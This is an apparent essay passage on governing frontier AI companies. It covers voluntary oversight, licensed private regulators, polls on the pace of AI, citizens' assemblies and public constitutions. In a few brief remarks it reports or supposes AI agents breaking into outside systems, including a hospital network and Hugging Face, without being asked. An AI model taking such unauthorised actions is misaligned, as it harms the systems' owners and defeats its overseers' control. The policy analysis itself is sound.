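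Other industries have tried voluntary oversight. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside audits and no real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its American members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. Membership may have let poor performers benefit from the reputation of good ones.

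The American nuclear industry did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant using experienced staff from other plants. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute raised standards partly because every company knew that one more accident could ruin them all. But he also found that it relied on the government regulator. Its inspectors had spent years pressing the owners of the Peach Bottom plant to improve, without much success, before the regulator closed it in 1987.

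AI companies share a fear, as nuclear companies do, judging by how quickly rival leaders endorsed Amodei's essay in September. But unlike the nuclear industry, they don't yet have a regulator to back up voluntary oversight.

Company practice may also be too weak to serve as a template for law. Mowshowitz thinks the top of Amodei's "race to the top" is "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law that copied Anthropic's practice would hold every company to an inadequate standard. Legislators can avoid this by copying the access that evaluators have rather than the tests a company uses today.

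Oversight also requires people who can evaluate the models. The Institute for Security and Technology says that most of what OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules needs in order to work "has yet to be built", including the organisations that would assess the models. The accord could help build them, since six large companies must now all find auditors at once. It could also worsen the shortage if the companies hire the few qualified people on terms that keep their findings private.

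### Licensed private regulators

Another way to build these organisations is to let private bodies regulate AI companies under a government licence. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, set out the idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It works in four stages:

1. A legislature authorises a government commission to license private regulators that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
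2. Each private regulator writes its own standards. An AI company may choose one and ask it for certification, or stay out altogether.
3. A certified company gets protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The protection does not cover a company that behaves recklessly or deceives its regulator.
4. The commission audits the private regulators and can take away the licence of one that ignores violations.

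A company that joins gains legal protection when customers misuse its certified models. If a criminal used a certified model to plan a fraud, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. If a company's own AI agents broke into a hospital's network without anyone asking them to, the hospital could presumably still sue the company, because this would not be misuse by a customer.

Ball's plan develops an idea that Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and licensed private regulators would compete to achieve them. Every company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Ball would instead make joining optional, which is easier to get through a legislature but lets the most reckless company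 stay out.

Competition among private regulators could raise standards. They can pay staff more than a government agency can, and they can replace an outdated test without waiting for new legislation. A regulator that found a cheaper way to detect a dangerous ability would win customers, and companies would get more safety for the same money.

Competition between private regulators could lower standards as easily as raise them, because AI companies would be choosing their own regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge the bonds they were selling. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch, the third large agency, won business from the other two, ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

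To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that protection from lawsuits is worth $100 million a year to a company. A strict regulator's rules cost it $60 million and a lax one's cost $20 million. The company will choose the lax regulator, because it gains $80 million that way instead of $40 million. Now suppose the commission may revoke the lax regulator's licence, in which case the company would lose its protection. If the chance of that is *q*, the company's expected gain under the lax regulator is 100(1 − *q*) − 20 million dollars, and it does better with the strict regulator once *q* is above 40%.

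More generally, to deter companies from choosing a lax regulator, the chance of losing the licence has to exceed the money saved by that choice, divided by the value of the protection. A government that never revokes a licence will get the lowest standard on offer. The commission must therefore be able to recognise a lax regulator, so the state needs less expertise under Ball's plan but still needs some.

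Making the protection more valuable would also push companies towards strict regulators, but people harmed by misuse would lose the right to sue. Amodei opposes that trade. Mowshowitz agrees, and considers liability vital but not sufficient on its own. A legislature that liked the rest of Ball's plan could offer certified companies a different benefit, such as faster approval for government contracts.

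### The schemes compared

The table sets these arrangements beside ordinary bank supervision, which is the model that Amodei and Karpf both refer to.

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who inspects | Who can halt work | Who can punish | Who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company, with shared practices to follow | Auditors whom the company hires | The company | Nobody under the accord | Any company |
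| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | METR or similar bodies | Anthropic | Nobody | Anthropic |
| Company pauses and delays | The company | Its own staff | The company | Nobody | The company |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | The companies together | Each company must show that its safeguards are adequate | Each company | Nobody, unless a law adopts the limits | Any company |
| A law on Amodei's five principles | Legislature and regulator | Auditors and embedded evaluators | The government | The government and courts | No company |
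| Licensed private regulators | Private regulators under a public licence | The same regulators | The company | The regulator, by ending certification | Any company, at the cost of its legal protection |
| Bank supervision | Legislature and regulators | Government examiners | The government | The government and courts | No bank |

A company that can withdraw from oversight at any time is most likely to do so when the checks begin to work against its interests, which is also when the public needs them most. OpenAI's profit cap lasted only until investors objected to it. The accord and Anthropic's evaluators have not yet been tested in this way.

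Companies could make voluntary oversight harder to abandon without waiting for Congress. Anthropic could sign a contract that gives its evaluators access for three years, lets them publish their findings without permission, and requires it to pay a large sum to a charity if it ends their access early. A court would enforce that like any other contract. The evaluators still couldn't stop a training run, but silencing them after a bad report would be expensive for the company.

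## Ways for the public to take part in the decision

Auditors, regulators and embedded evaluators are supposed to act on the public's behalf. Some reformers want ordinary people to take part more directly, and they often call this "democratising AI". Companies also use that phrase when they release a cheap or free product.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four things that the phrase can mean:

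1. Use: more people can use AI systems.
2. Development: more people can build or adapt them.
3. Profits: more people share the money that AI earns.
4. Governance: more people have a say in decisions about AI.

A company could offer a free chatbot, publish the parameters of an older model and pay every adult a yearly dividend, and still decide by itself what to build next. Only the fourth meaning, governance, concerns who decides. The four meanings can also conflict. Publishing a powerful model helps outside developers, but it overrides the majority if most people would rather keep the model unpublished. Seger and colleagues give governance the main role because people need some way to settle such conflicts.

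Researchers often use "democratisation" more loosely. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language technology and machine learning that used the term, and found that 75% stated no goal for it. The rest mostly used it to mean wider access, especially for people without expertise.

### What the companies have asked the public

Anthropic trains Claude partly on the principles in its constitution. In the original method, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle. It then compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted the principles better, and further training rewarded answers like the ones it picked. Changing the principles therefore changes the model, so the public could influence the model by helping to decide what the principles are.

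In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. Anthropic's report, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), gives totals of 1,127 contributed statements and 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the widely supported statements into principles and trained an experimental model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, though the public put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. Landemore notes in an August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, that the resulting model was less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's constitution.

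The experimental model never became a product, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. Landemore points out, however, that a small internal team wrote the new constitution published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Anthropic decided both times how much of the public's work to use.

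OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". In August 2025 OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, a survey of about 1,000 people in several countries on how its models should behave. The company compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the models' intended behaviour, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

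Companies can consult people on a much larger scale than this. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. It later held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week.

Lovely's complaint that such exercises are little better than market research applies more to Anthropic's 2025 interviews than to the 2023 consultation. The interviews asked the company's own users how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, which could also be useful for marketing. The consultation asked people, whether or not they were customers, which principles an AI should follow, and their answers changed a model in ways that Anthropic could measure. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues,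 2024) calls the Anthropic and Meta exercises "initial steps" and proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging later efforts.

Even with a generous score on such a scale, the main part of Lovely's complaint still holds. The companies chose the subjects and could ignore the answers. None of the exercises let participants decide whether a company should train a more capable model, or how soon.

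### What people tell pollsters

Polls at least let someone outside the companies choose the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls on the pace of AI, from Fox News, CBS News, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC and The Economist.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
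| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
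| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

Quinnipiac and CBS asked similar questions about AI development within two weeks of each other, but 77% of respondents chose to stop or slow down in the Quinnipiac poll and 55% in the CBS poll. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and gave a reason for the delay, and more than twice as many people chose to stop as in the CBS poll. These results help assess the objection that nobody voted for this technology. Most Americans would apparently vote for slower development with safety checks, but far fewer would vote to end it.

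In three of the four polls that reported results by party, most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast. In the fourth, the CBS poll, 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down. President Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides some evidence about whom people trust to control AI. In the Pew Research Center's August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The survey predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. But if most people still distrust both the government and the companies, that is a reason to look for a body independent of both.

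Frazier (2026) warns in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls provide "only broad indicators" of how people might judge particular proposals. Someone answering a pollster has a few seconds to respond and cannot ask what the downsides of a slowdown would be.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

A citizens' assembly gives members of the public time to hear evidence, argue about it and make recommendations. Organisers choose the members by lottery, a method called sortition, so that the group roughly mirrors the population. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

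Landemore and Tang want a global assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance. They had already argued for sortition in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). In their September 2026 essay, they argue that the players in the stag hunt will hold back only if there is verification and a witness all the players find credible.

Embedded evaluators could help with verification by reporting whether a company keeps to an agreed pace. But Landemore and Tang point out that the companies bring in these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves. That would do little to reassure a competitor, and even less to reassure the Chinese government. An assembly that represented humanity's diversity and was independent of both companies and national governments would not side with any competitor in the race.

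Forty or a hundred people chosen by lot would be independent, but they could not tell from training records whether Anthropic had broken a speed limit, so they would have to rely on the evaluators for that. They could decide how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research, a question Dahl thought technical experts had no special claim to settle. It would be most sensible for the assembly to set the limit and the evaluators to check whether companies stay within it.

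#### Choosing the members

Organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change used two lotteries to choose its members. The first, weighted by population, picked 100 places around the world. Local organisations then recruited candidates near each place, and the second lottery chose one from each. An AI assembly that matched the world's population would have about four Americans and 17 Chinese among its 100 members. The Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government, and the US government could then refuse to accept the assembly as a neutral witness.

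A hundred people is also a small sample. If 55% of the world's people favoured a slowdown, a random group of 100 would lack a majority for it about 18% of the time. A group of 1,000 would lack one less than 0.1% of the time. Discussion might change members' minds, but a narrow vote in a small assembly would still be a weak basis for restricting an industry.

#### What the assembly would decide

A citizens' assembly would be too slow to approve individual models. Ireland's assembly on abortion first met in October 2016, and the country did not vote until May 2018. *AI Governance*, published by DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that deliberation may be a way to slow things down on purpose, "just enough" to reach legitimate and safe decisions, but this would work only if someone made the companies wait.

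It would be better to give assemblies work that doesn't depend on speed. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance, within which officials would act quickly in an emergency. It could also review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. On the pace of AI, members might decide how much human supervision to require when AI helps build its successors, and a regulator would apply that rule to each case.

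#### What would give the decision force

In the August essay, Landemore proposes a faster start, in three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft statement within months.
2. People discuss and correct the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly approves, changes or replaces the result. The United Nations would be the natural convener.

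The result would be a global constitution for AI. Courts could not enforce it, but Landemore expects it to gain authority over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on computing power and chips.

The comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because the UN adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948 but the two treaties that turned most of it into binding law did not take effect until 1976. Withholding chips would work faster, but the United States controls much of the supply and is unlikely to restrict its own access. Discussing company pledges in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), Audrey Tang writes that investors pressed managers to replace the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer only once the Montreal Protocol had set a date for ending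 their use.

National assemblies have had more influence when somebody promised that their work would lead to a real decision. Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, which recommended legalising abortion. A parliamentary committee took up its report, and 66% of voters approved the change to the constitution. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. The members rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average. A legislature that wanted a citizens' assembly on AI to have influence could commit in advance to voting on every recommendation within six months.

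The first stage of the August plan has its own problem, because it relies on the companies' models to summarise what people want. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey answers from 88 countries. Many of the models held more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. Using several models and reporting results by region, as the essay suggests, would help, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still be collecting and summarising what the public thinks of them. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI in this way.

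Landemore defends an imperfect start by pointing out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. American women waited from 1788 until 1920 for a constitutional guarantee of the vote. People left out of an AI constitution may not have that long if transformative AI is only a few years away.

Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting up a permanent global assembly, with climate as its first subject. In July 2026, a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for including citizens in the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum.

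### A public constitution and public hearings

A country could act without waiting for others. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that citizens write a constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations. Every company would then have to use it, or have strong incentives to, when training frontier models for that country.

Abiri, a law professor, thinks AI systems lack legitimacy because people can't follow how a model reaches a decision, and because the model isn't part of any political community whose members reason with one another. Anthropic's constitution helps a little with the first problem, because anyone can read and criticise the principles. It doesn't help with the second, because Anthropic wrote them alone. If citizens wrote the principles, they would at least be debating their own rules.

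The plan would give public input far more force than the 2023 consultation had, because Anthropic could not write the next version by itself. It would also give a government a new power over what models say. An American law that told companies which values their chatbots must express would probably face a First Amendment challenge, and a ruling party might use the drafting to favour its own opinions. Abiri presents the plan as a thought experiment and assumes that training on a constitution works as its developers describe, but models don't always behave as their developers intend, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed. The constitution also wouldn't limit how fast a company builds new models, because it governs only how models behave.

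Barkett is more concerned with the companies than with their models. On Barkett's account, the leaders' essays are more than public relations, so outsiders need institutions where they can contest the companies' authority as well as disclosure rules. One remedy is a forum where the companies must speak as commercial actors with their own interests, not simply as humanity's representatives.

American electricity regulation offers a rough model. When a utility wants to raise its prices, it files its accounts with a state commission, its managers testify under oath, and lawyers for consumers cross-examine them. An AI company might similarly have to explain, before a very large training run, how much it expects to earn and who would bear the losses if something went wrong. The value of such a hearing would depend heavily on its rules. Senate hearings already put executives in front of elected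 officials, and Leach found senators repeating the companies' claims. Opponents with their own experts and the right to see internal documents would be less likely to accept those claims.

A hearing in Washington would still leave out most of the world. Barkett notes that the essays of Altman and Amodei present people in poor countries as beneficiaries of AI but give them no part in writing the vision. A global assembly would do more for them than a better-run commission.

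### The case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that involving more people in more decisions about AI is the wrong aim. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he makes five objections:

1. The demand rests on weak grounds, because the use of AI does not usually call for the kind of justification that political power does.
2. Participation duplicates institutions that already exist, such as legislatures and regulators.
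3. It takes time and money, which people do not have in equal amounts.
4. Participants can overlook moral problems, so wide involvement may create new injustices.
5. It is a poor remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

Himmelreich would rather make existing government administration more democratic. For frontier AI, that might mean publishing the White House's framework for testing models, or giving Congress a say in who runs CAISI.

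The first objection is persuasive for a company that uses AI to sort invoices, but much weaker for a frontier firm whose decisions could endanger people who never dealt with it. Sortition partly addresses the third objection, because organisers can pay members and cover childcare, whereas an open meeting attracts people with free evenings. The fourth also applies to legislatures and companies, so it is no particular reason to prefer them.

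Critics also doubt that ordinary people know enough, although residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned enough about genetic engineering in 1976 to advise their city council. But members of an assembly depend on the experts they hear, and many people who understand frontier AI work for the companies, used to work for them or hope to. Whoever chooses the witnesses could therefore quietly steer the result. Letting the companies and their critics each call witnesses would be safer than leaving the choice to one organiser.

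Himmelreich's strongest argument is that assemblies are redundant. Congress could already pass a licensing law without an assembly recommending it, and if Congress ignores the polls, it can ignore the assembly too. Elections also bring the public's worries into government. Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats used the administration's resistance to AI regulation as a line of attack in the 2026 midterm campaign. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* adds that research on AI and democracy focuses too heavily on sortition and deliberation, ideas that have inspired AI companies to fund such research. A company might well prefer funding an assembly to being regulated, because it can decline the assembly's advice.

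The objection is weakest for people outside the United States, because even a more democratic US administration would answer only to Americans. A global assembly would give everyone else a chance to be heard that no existing institution offers, but it would have to persuade the US and Chinese governments to act on its decisions.
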